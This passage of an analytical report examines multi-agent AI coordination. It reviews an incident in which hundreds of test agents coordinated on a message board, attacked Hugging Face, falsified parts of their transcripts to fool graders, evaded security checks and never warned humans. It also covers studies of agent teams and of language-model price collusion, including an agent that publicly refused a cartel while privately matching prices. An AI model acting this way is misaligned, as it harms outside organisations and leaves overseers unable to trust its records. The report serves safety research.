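Agents also justified the attack by pointing to what other agents were doing. One acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task but wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents' agreement was poor evidence that the attack was acceptable, because they ran on only two models and read the same board, whereas hundreds of human colleagues might have judged the matter separately.

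Messages on the board also sometimes led agents to hold back. An agent that had gained access to someone's email credentials considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to request access. It asked for consent on the board, another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it, though these agents were themselves working from a hacked machine. Some agents also read about the attack and refused to take part. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

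No agent warned a human, though between three and six considered it. Some of these reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no user to tell, and none looked for another way to reach a person. One agent that found an exposed key called for urgent containment, but addressed the call to the board.

None of the 1,200 agents gave a warning. If they had decided independently, this would suggest that fewer than about 1 in 400 agents would give one. They did not decide independently, so the true rate in other settings could be higher. The result is still evidence against expecting some members of a large group to report the rest. Developers could give agents a contact for reports and tell them about it, to test how much of the silence came from the lack of an obvious way to report.

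### Concealment

At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% made part of their transcript show something that had not happened. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small trials. The agents' stated aim was to deceive a grader they imagined, and they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. But they tried to evade automated security checks, and some attached harmless-looking descriptions to malicious changes on Hugging Face's systems.

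The two reports disagree about how serious the tampering was. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues describe altered output in transcripts that OpenAI gave them and that they took to be the real record. This matters because people who oversee agents rely on such records, and a false entry written for a grader would also mislead a human reader.

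The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is also less certain than it seems. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

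### Rewards, impossible tasks and training to collaborate

OpenAI's models learn partly by reinforcement, which makes actions more likely if they led to a good grade, including cheating. For example, one agent in training had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place that held the original, copied it, and received a reward. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. This convincingly explains why the agents cheated, but it does not explain why they cheated together.

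Impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to look for help. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one (0.93/198 against 0.07/700). Time may explain part of this difference, because agents work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to use the board.

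Having an impossible task was also not enough on its own to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, at least about 4,400 had a task from the unsolved group, far more than the 1,200 that used the board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, which would be at least 269 tasks, more than the unsolved group contains. Either that estimate is too high, or OpenAI's models had already passed dozens of impossible tasks by cheating, which the grader would not have detected.

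The third explanation is that OpenAI trains its leading models to split a job among subagents, which exchange messages through an official tool. OpenAI believes the models generalised from this and began to collaborate through any channel they could find, even when the tool was off. During one training run for the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, reports a similar view from other commentators, who found the messages unsurprising in a model tuned towards cooperation.

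This explanation is plausible, and it would account for why the agents obeyed messages like "GO", since a subagent is supposed to follow instructions from another agent. A simpler possibility is that the research model learned directly that message boards lead to rewards, because a working one was available during its training. To distinguish the two explanations, OpenAI would have to train one model without the collaboration tool and another without access to an improvised board, and it has not reported doing so.

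None of these explanations makes the behaviour less worrying for the future. Companies want agents that persist with hard tasks and work well in teams, so they will keep training for both. Impossible tasks are also common outside tests, for example because a file is missing or a password has expired.

### What the missing safeguards change

OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without the system prompt (standing instructions) and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products, and without the second model that can review risky actions. OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour but did not run them on these tests.

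The absence of safeguards hardly affects what the incident shows about capability, since agents that can break into a company without safeguards have the skill to do it. It matters much more for propensity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the prompt and software that ChatGPT uses. If an agent without them misbehaved in one run in 50, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 200 cases in a million runs. OpenAI gives no separate figure for agents that can read messages from misbehaving peers, and in July such messages overcame the hesitation of at least one agent.

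Classifiers and monitors reduce the model's opportunity to act on its inclinations, whereas a prompt tries to change the inclinations themselves. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitor with hindsight, so detecting this incident is weak evidence of how it would handle a new one. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June staff received one, identified the message board, and let the test continue.

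The July behaviour is therefore mainly evidence about agents inside AI companies, where developers often test their strongest models with the fewest restrictions. It does not show how OpenAI's products typically behave.

### A second case at the UK AI Security Institute

Later the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It too had switched off the developers' classifiers, but unlike OpenAI, it had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

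One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for using accounts and files it had left behind, and agents in other runs found and used them. This makes it less likely that the behaviour in July depended on something peculiar to OpenAI's training. However, this coordination was much simpler than running a message board with owners and vetoes, as the agents did in July.

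Unlike the July incident, this case has a known number of runs. The 19 actions occurred in ten runs, and both of the actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run. Nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 included an unsanctioned action (21%), compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates cover misbehaviour of any kind, so they are weak evidence of how often agents coordinate. AISI also notes that most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and that errors in the instructions led some agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules. Some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

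### Did the group become more ambitious?

The Cooperative AI Foundation's suggestion that rogue groups tend to have ambitious goals concerns which groups form. A group's goals might also grow after it has formed, and the July evidence for this is mixed. The agents certainly became willing to go further. In the board's first hours, most messages were about solving the tasks validly. By 10 July most were about tricking the grader, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% were about the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected credentials and access because the group might find them useful. But the coordinator that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers had no clear account of how the attack would help and only hoped to find something worth sharing.

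However, the final aim was to pass a test. The board's main organiser hoped Hugging Face's machines were connected to the test, and it seems to have lost interest when a search found no connection. An attacker that wanted power for its own sake would have had good reason to stay.

The escalation may not have required a group. OpenAI found that its agents often used more extreme methods the longer they worked on a task. In AISI's most serious case, a single Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. So the July evidence supports the narrower claim that a persistent group will use increasingly drastic means to reach an ordinary goal. That behavior is still dangerous, but it gives little reason to expect groups to develop more ambitious goals of their own.

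### Capability, propensity and the missing comparison

Rao describes two opposed readings of the incident. In one, it was an early outbreak of machine civilisation, with institutions and sacrifice. In the other, it was an ordinary security failure caused by poor isolation, exposed credentials and careless testing. The second reading is right about how the agents got out, and a better-designed store might have prevented the incident. But poor security only gave the agents the opportunity, and does not explain why hundreds of them used it for a joint attack.

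The incident is about the strongest evidence of capability that a single case can provide. Without human direction, hundreds of agents set up a channel, divided the work and broke into a real company. The incident also proves that there is some propensity to do this, at least for these models under these conditions.

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents we count. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents in total, at most about 3.5% of them joined. The first figure covers agents that had already spent hours among others who were cheating, while the second includes many that had solvable tasks or small budgets and never saw the board, so we can't apply either figure directly to a company that uses a few dozen agents to write software.

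How much the agents gained from coordinating is even harder to measure. OpenAI writes that the board amplified their abilities well beyond what any one of them might have achieved alone, but reports no test of this. Wijk and colleagues, more cautiously, think that even a single long-running agent of similar skill would probably have missed some of the group's milestones, but they could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

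It is unclear whether the attack required more than one agent. One agent asked for Hugging Face credentials, a second found them, and a third was the first to run commands on the servers, so it seems that no single agent could have completed the attack. But the second agent also discovered the flaw that made the break-in possible, which means it carried out two of the most important steps. It might have managed the rest if it had been given the budget of the other 700 agents.

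Settling this would require a comparison group of agents that could not communicate, and nobody ran one. Running one now with the original model would be difficult because OpenAI has cut off access to it, even for its own researchers. The nearest available substitute is GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up only about one in 20 of the attackers.

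## What teams of agents achieve that separate agents do not

Nobody has rerun the July attack without the message board, but studies from 2025 and 2026 compared communicating agents with separate ones on other work. The communicating teams did several times better on a few tasks, about equally well on others, and worse than a single agent on many.

Whether a team of agents shows an advantage depends on the baseline. Researchers can compare the team with the same number of agents working separately, which isolates the effect of communication, or with one agent that gets the whole budget, which tests whether forming a group was worthwhile. A team can outperform one of these baselines and still do worse than the other.

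### A search for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) described a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. A team of 45 agents received identical instructions and shared a forum, and each agent had its own virtual machine. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that could not communicate and assigned each a different section of the code.

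| Agents running on Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team, all code | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Team, core code only | about 133 | 27 million | 4.9 |
| Separate agents, core code only | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

The team found almost 13 times as many flaws as the separate agents but used four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many per token. Most of that advantage came from where the team searched. Anthropic had told the separate agents to search only the core directories of each project, while the team could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the core. Excluding those, the team found 4.9 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate. Chance could account for the remaining gap, because the separate agents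 found only 21 flaws and their true rate could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 4.9 per million tokens.

The core-only figure is somewhat unfair to the team, however, because it excludes the flaws outside the core but includes the tokens used to find them. If the team used half of its tokens on code outside the core, its rate inside the core was also 9.9. A fairer test would let the separate agents search anywhere, or confine the team to the core.

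Anthropic also helped the separate agents by assigning each its own section of code, so that they did not duplicate one another's work. A team has to arrange this for itself. The team's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated searching in the future, but these results don't yet show that it does.

The two searches had 12 flaws in common. That is under 5% of the team's total, but more than half of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. If all core flaws were equally easy to find, this would suggest that the team had found about 57% of them (12 out of 21), which would put the total at around 233 and leave about 100 undiscovered. The true total is probably higher, since both searches would tend to find the easy flaws.

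Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary, and running both yielded 275 flaws instead of 266. But a second run of the same team might also have found flaws that the first one missed, since the team was still finding new ones at a roughly constant rate as its run went on. The small overlap is therefore better evidence that many flaws remained than that teams and separate agents find different kinds.

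### Building one program together

An agent that misses a flaw does not spoil the work of an agent searching elsewhere. The fantasy game described at the start of this report requires more coordination, because each part has to fit the others. Anthropic gave this task to groups of 10 to 80 agents, using five models, and measured in two ways how well they worked together.

The first measure is the merge share, the fraction of pull requests (proposed changes to the program) that the group had merged into the main version by the end of the 12 hours. It fell as groups grew, most steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents on these two models opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, and merged few of them. Pull requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

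The other measure, the code-sharing score, captures how much an agent works on files that others also write. Let w be the fraction of a file that the agent wrote itself, so that others wrote 1 − w. The score is the average of 1 − w over all the agent's files, weighted by w:

score = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w.

An agent that wrote all of one file and half of another scores (0 + 0.25) / 1.5, or about 0.17. An agent that wrote a tenth of each of five files scores 0.9. The weighting keeps a trivial edit from looking like teamwork. If the sole author of one file writes 2% of another, its score rises only from 0 to about 0.02.

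Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had high merge shares but low code-sharing scores. Their agents mostly worked in separate files, so their proposals had little to conflict with. This is a sensible way to organise some projects, but it avoids the difficulty the experiment was meant to test. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, combined a high merge share with a relatively high code-sharing score, which means its agents changed the same files and still got their changes accepted.

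Neither measure covers the quality of the changes. All the groups produced bad games, with incomprehensible interfaces and a pace no human player could follow. Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one agent in charge as chief executive, made little difference. Anthropic also reported no comparison with a single agent, so the experiment measures how smoothly agents work together but not what they gain from it.

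*CooperBench* (2026) does include that comparison. In its tasks, two agents each add a new feature to the same program, and the features may interfere with each other. For example, one agent changes how the program saves images while the other adds backups to that process. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent that built both features. These are 2025 models, and the gap may well be smaller for newer ones, given how much better Sonnet 5 did than Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's experiment.

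Teams are also limited because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first branch of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two projects. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. Doubling the number of copies therefore adds less variety than doubling the number of people would.

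### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. Formalising a proof means writing out every step in a language that a computer can check, and a proof of this size was expected to take people years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, describes how dozens of agents formalised a proof of the theorem in 11 days, using a language called Lean. The timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives the dates of the run as 7 to 17 August.

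The agents' first attempts failed. They lost track of the state of the project and, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), also duplicated work. DAPLab is the Columbia University group that developed Prove2Me, the software that solved the problem. The software keeps a map that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could split a hard statement into parts, and the others could look up which unproved parts were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so agents did not interfere with each other's work, and plain-language descriptions helped them find results they could reuse.

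The agents failed without Prove2Me and succeeded with it, which is the clearest sign in the project that organisation mattered. But the platform also made Lean run faster and helped agents work around their limited memory, and both would have benefited a single agent too.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic then repeated the feat with 1,000 agents. One lead agent was told to split up the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. Instead of Prove2Me, the agents used a general-purpose database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. Such a database can handle many simultaneous entries without mixing them up, so two agents that try to claim the same task at once need not both do it. Agents submitted finished proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them.

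| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Internal model similar to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Shared workspace | Prove2Me | Database and code repository |
| Human direction | Occasional instructions | None during the run |
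| Help from the earlier formal proof | None | 47 proved lemmas |

The second team was about nine times as fast, but it had at least ten times as many agents. Even if the first run kept 99 agents working around the clock, it used about 26,000 agent-hours, fewer than the second run's 28,700. The extra agents can explain the shorter time, but not why the second team needed only a third of the tokens. Coordination might have saved some tokens by preventing duplicate work, but a better model or starting point might also have reduced the number needed.

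The second team had a much better starting point. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it), along with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas (minor results used in larger proofs) from the first run. Deciding what the milestones should be is a large part of the work in such a project. But the second team had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to point out priorities. Because so many things changed at once, it is impossible to tell from the two runs how much any one change contributed.

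They do show that a team can finish work in a day that no single agent could, although the gain per token is unknown. At 100 tokens a second, one agent would need about 230 days to write two billion tokens. Giving each of the 60 statements to a separate agent would also have taken too long, because the average statement took about 33 million tokens, or nearly four days of writing at that speed. Unless separate agents could have managed with far fewer tokens, several had to work on the same statement and fit their results together to finish in a day.

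### One agent with the whole budget

When there is no deadline, a single agent competes well with a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on six sets of tasks, running each model as one agent, as several separate agents whose results were combined at the end, and as three kinds of team whose agents communicated, all on roughly the same budget. The table gives average success rates on five of the six sets.

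| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Best communicating team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | about 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | about 21% | 35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | about 56% | 66% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 35% |

Kim and colleagues emphasise the success of agent teams in financial analysis, where teams performed 81% better than one agent. The work divides naturally, since one agent can read the news about a company while another reads its official filings. But separate agents achieved most of this improvement without communicating, and communication added only about 8 percentage points.

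In Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than one agent. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts it. A team with an orchestrator would assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and would spend much of its budget on messages about these steps. Communication still doubled the success rate of the separate agents, from 17% to 35%. That comparison shows a large gain from coordination, but an attacker facing a similar task would do better to use one agent.

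Averaged over all tasks and types of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent. They also tended to do worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks in a set. Teams will not necessarily matter less as models improve, because better models also get harder tasks, on which their success rates start low again.

The budgets in this study were only loosely equal. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues set no firm token limit for each task, and that teams with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Some of the teams' wins may therefore come from extra computation, but that is a less plausible explanation for their losses.

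*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) turns this asymmetry into a rule. Researchers can credit a team with a gain only after comparing it with a baseline that used at least as many resources. They can rule out a gain if a baseline did as well with no more resources than the team. *PACE* applies this rule to nine published studies and finds 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the model could answer several times and combine the results. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than baselines that used repeated answers or a matched budget.

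An experiment by Choi and colleagues, one of the nine studies, shows how this happens. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time. A majority vote among five agents' first answers, before they had read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time, and after the agents debated, they were right 71.5% of the time. The improvement came from having five attempts, and the debate reduced it, so comparing the debate only with a single answer would wrongly suggest that debating helped.

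Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason for such losses. Let Y be the right answer to a question, C everything a single agent has in front of it, and M the messages that a team writes on the basis of C. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, then says that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can leave out a clue but cannot add one that was missing from the original. An agent that works only from colleagues' messages therefore knows at most as much as one that has read everything itself.

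Tran and Kiela's experiments mostly support this. With 500 tokens of reasoning per question, single agents correctly answered an average of 39.0% of questions that require several facts in sequence, compared with 38.0% for debating teams and 37.6% for teams that worked in sequence. Debating teams were ahead at 100 tokens (37.0% against 29.0%), but Tran and Kiela consider that too few for useful reasoning.

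The theorem has two important limits. It assumes that the single agent makes full use of what it has read, but real models overlook things in long or cluttered texts, so a team that splits up the reading may do better. It also assumes that the team starts from the same information as the single agent. Agents that explore a computer network or run experiments each discover things that were not in any agent's instructions, so they can tell one another something new. A single agent could in principle make the same discoveries, but only one after another.

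Messages also use up the agents' token budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, once for the agent that writes it and once for the agent that reads it. On a forum, the total grows with the number of readers. If one of 45 agents posts 200 tokens and all the others read them, the post uses 9,000 tokens that the agents could have used for the task.

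### Sharing progress that agents can check

The best evidence for a coordination gain comes from long tasks in which agents can tell whether they are making progress. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 puzzle games with six to ten levels each. The games come without instructions, so the agents have to work out the rules by playing. Newer models find these games easy, so the paper used an older one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which almost always fails on its own.

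Five communicating agents solved 8.0% of the games. Five agents working separately solved 2.2%, counting a game as solved if any of them solved it. It took 33 separate agents to match the team. The team used nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents, but the 33 used 4.9 times as many as the team, so extra computation does not explain the team's advantage.

In one game, none of 64 attempts by a single agent succeeded, while teams of five succeeded in 13 of 20 (65%). The teams are unlikely to have done better only because five agents have more chances to get lucky. A model that fails 64 times in a row probably has a success rate below 5%, so the chance that at least one of five separate attempts succeeds would be below 23%.

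The gain was uneven, however. Teams solved only four of the 25 games, and they got less far than separate agents in seven. Separate agents were also ahead until each agent had written about 400,000 tokens, because the benefits of sharing take time to outweigh the effort it takes. The comparison also does not show how one agent would do if allowed five times as many moves, which matters because a team that pools what it learns can try more moves on each level.

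Park and colleagues attribute the gain to what they call verified progress sharing. Completing a level proves that an idea works, so the other agents can adopt it and start from there. The agents' instructions encouraged this: they were to pursue different approaches, post evidence, and adopt another agent's approach only if it was clearly better. A pair of communicating agents did no better than two separate ones on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks in which agents can't easily tell which of two partial solutions is better.

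The same mechanism may help with research. Park and colleagues had four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spend 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits. The best team got it down to 1,957 bytes while keeping the required accuracy, compared with 3,160 for the best separate agent and 2,461 for the best human solution the researchers knew of.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found less benefit from communication alone. The study compared one agent, four separate agents, and a team of four that could see one another's solutions, spending the same amount of money on each setup. At first the team was 13% ahead of the separate agents on one optimisation problem and slightly behind on another. All the groups then stalled, because agents with a long history of attempts made smaller and smaller changes. When the team periodically discarded everything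 except its best solution and started afresh, it beat the separate agents by 10% on average across four tasks.

Coordination alone does not account for that 10%, because the separate agents in the main comparison never started afresh. In a follow-up on one task, Tan and colleagues let every group start afresh. The team improved by 9.2% and the separate agents by 7.0%, but the separate agents began from a better solution and finished slightly ahead, with about 1.05 million points against 1.04 million. That difference means little with only three runs of each. On this task, most of the benefit seems to have come from starting afresh, which a single agent can also do.

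### The kinds of task that reward coordination

These studies suggest that coordination helps when one agent can finish a piece of work, another can check it, and the rest can build on it. Formal proofs suit this unusually well, because Lean checks every step and an agent can use another agent's lemma without having to trust it. Puzzle games with levels suit it too. When the pieces are independent, as in the search for flaws, much of the benefit comes simply from having more agents. A team mostly adds overhead when the work is a short sequence of steps.

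*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that agents struggled when they had to agree on a target, move into position and act at the same moment, but had less trouble when one agent created an opportunity that another used a little later. Most language models achieved only about 6% of the possible score overall, whatever the difficulty setting.

Breaking into a computer system has several of the features that favour a team. A stolen password either works or it doesn't, so other agents can test it immediately, and they can still use it hours after one agent posts it. The agents in the July attack shared credentials and tools this way. Feedback on a disinformation campaign is much slower and less certain, so there is less reason to expect a large gain from sharing progress, although many agents working separately could still do a lot of harm. This comparison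 is an inference from harmless tasks, and only an experiment on attacks themselves could confirm it.

Some of the negative results may not hold for newer models. Kim and colleagues and *CooperBench* tested models from 2025 or earlier, and their teams were held back partly by coordination mistakes, such as pointless subtasks and conflicting edits. Sonnet 5 handled shared files better than its predecessors, and the second Fermat team managed without the specialised platform that the first had needed, though it also had a list of milestones to follow. Tran and Kiela's argument is more likely to hold because it does not depend on how skilled the agents are. When one agent can read everything relevant and has time to use it, even a perfectly coordinated team has no information advantage.

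## Price collusion between AI sellers

The agents in the teams described so far shared a goal. Sellers in one market are rivals, but they can also gain by coordinating at their customers' expense. This takes no extra work, because they only have to stop undercutting one another. Economists have a standard model of what sellers would do without coordination, which provides the baseline that was missing for the July attack.

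### The Bertrand game

In a Bertrand game, sellers of the same product each choose a price, and buyers go to the cheapest seller. Sellers that tie for the lowest price share the buyers equally. Suppose three sellers pay 10 for each unit, and 300 buyers want one unit each and will pay up to 20.

If all three charge 20, each sells 100 units at a margin of 10 and earns 1,000. A cartel would choose this price because no other price earns the group more than 3,000. But a seller that cuts its price to 19.99 attracts all 300 buyers and earns 2,997. The other two then have the same reason to undercut it. The price keeps falling until it reaches 10, or a penny above, where a further cut would leave no profit. Competition therefore brings profits down to about zero, even with only three sellers.

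Playing repeatedly changes this, because rivals can punish a price cut. Suppose the sellers charge 20 until somebody undercuts, and then charge 10 for ever. Let δ be a seller's patience, meaning how much a unit of profit in the next round is worth to it now. Sticking to the high price is worth 1,000 + 1,000δ + 1,000δ² + …, which adds up to 1,000 / (1 − δ). Undercutting is worth about 3,000 once and nothing afterwards. Collusion is stable if

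1,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3,000,

so δ must be at least 2/3. With n sellers, each gets 1/n of the cartel's profit in every round by colluding, or all of it once by undercutting, and the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Two sellers need a patience (δ) of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion and eight need 0.875, so collusion gets harder as sellers are added. For sellers that change prices often, though, the condition is easy to meet. A firm that discounts the future by 10% a year has a δ of about 0.9997 from one day to the next, enough to sustain a cartel of more than a thousand sellers. The practical difficulties are settling on a high price and noticing when a seller undercuts it.

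Collusion may not happen even when the condition is met, because charging 10 in every round is also stable, however patient the sellers are. The argument also assumes that nobody knows when the game will end. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody can punish a price cut in that round, so the high price collapses there, then in the round before, and so on back to the start. Experiments are needed to show which of these outcomes AI sellers reach.

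### The collusion index

Researchers measure how far a market has moved from competition towards a cartel with the collusion index:

index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

The index is 0 under competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. If the three sellers all charge 16, they together earn 300 × 6 = 1,800, and the index is (1,800 − 0) / (3,000 − 0) = 0.6. The competitive profit is what the sellers would earn without coordinating, so the index is their gain from coordination as a share of the largest possible gain.

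The index uses profits because a high price can be a mistake. If all three sellers charge 25, nobody buys, and the index is 0 although the price is far above the competitive level. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes an AI seller that made this mistake. It priced a Coke well above its competitors and would not lower the price even when sales stopped. An index near 0 can therefore mean either that prices are competitive or that they are too high for anyone to buy, so *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds a price index and a separate category for prices above the monopoly level.

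Most studies use a version of the game in which the products differ slightly, so a price cut attracts only some of a rival's customers. The competitive price is then somewhat above cost, but the index works the same way.

### From learning algorithms to language models

In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let Q-learning algorithms set the prices in such a market. A Q-learning algorithm tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of how profitable each one is in each situation. The algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. They punished a price cut by lowering their own prices, then gradually raised them again over several rounds. This showed that collusion can arise without anybody programming it. But the algorithms needed long and costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them, so it was doubtful that real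 firms would use them.

Language models can arrive at high prices without such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two language-model agents in the same kind of market and told each, in plain language, to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, and did not reveal that the competitor was a computer. The agents saw all past prices and their own sales, but had no other contact with each other. Within a few dozen rounds, they reached prices well above the competitive level.

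Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and the two firms' combined profit came close to what a monopolist would have earned. Another version mentioned that a lower price can increase sales, and prices were lower but still above the competitive level. Neither version looks improper, so it is hard to regulate pricing agents by inspecting their instructions.

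Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents kept prices up. Agents with the first version wrote more about avoiding price wars in their reasoning. To see whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers rewound a simulation, replaced an agent's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars from another session, and resumed the simulation. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the agents' own explanations because the researchers changed the reasoning and observed the effect.

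Later work mostly extends these findings. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) used a Cournot game, in which sellers choose quantities instead of prices, and found that agents selling several products divided the market between them. In an August 2026 revision, Fish and colleagues report that their results also hold in auctions and with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those available when they began.

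In October 2026, *Who Leads and Who Collects* tested whether sellers collude less when they use models from different vendors, as competing firms in real markets may do. Its four sellers ran on Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. Mixing the models did not in itself reduce collusion. The effect depended on which models competed, because they differed widely in how they treated rivals, even at roughly equal capability. The experiment used each provider's cheapest models with as little reasoning as possible, so the differences between stronger models may be larger or smaller.

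### With and without a private channel

Anthropic ran a Bertrand game in 2026 with three to eight agents. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic ran the game without direct communication, the agents used a public list of prices to match one another to the penny.

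The messages clearly show that the agents with a private channel agreed to fix prices. The result for agents without a private channel is harder to interpret, because competition also produces matching prices. For example, three sellers that all charge 10.01 have matching prices but earn almost nothing. Anthropic, which could see the prices, calls the behaviour collusion, but does not report the price level or the profits, so readers cannot calculate the index.

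### Agreement, tacit collusion and identical choices

Sellers can arrive at the same high price in three ways. Under an explicit agreement, they promise each other to keep prices high. In tacit collusion, they promise nothing, but each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Copies of one model may also choose the same high price without considering retaliation, because they have the same instructions and reason alike.

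Buyers pay the same whether sellers agree on prices or match each other's prices without an agreement, but the remedies differ. A monitor that reads messages can catch only explicit agreements. Competition law has a similar gap, since it generally forbids agreements between sellers but allows a seller to match a price it can see. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes an agent that refused an invitation to join a cartel, writing "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Someone who read only the messages would have counted this as good behaviour.

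Forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round can distinguish tacit collusion from sellers simply choosing the same price. Suppose three sellers all charge 18 and earn 800 each per round, and the experimenter makes one of them charge 17. That seller earns 2,100 in that round, a gain of 1,300. If the others stay at 18, the threat of retaliation was not what kept the price up. If the price instead drops to 12 for three rounds and then returns to 18, each seller earns 200 instead of 800 in each of those rounds. The seller that made the cut loses 1,800, more than it gained. The return to 18 matters because ordinary competitors also respond to a price cut, but they would have no reason to raise their prices together afterwards.

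| | Closing the private channel | Forcing one price cut | Hiding rivals' prices |
|---|---|---|---|
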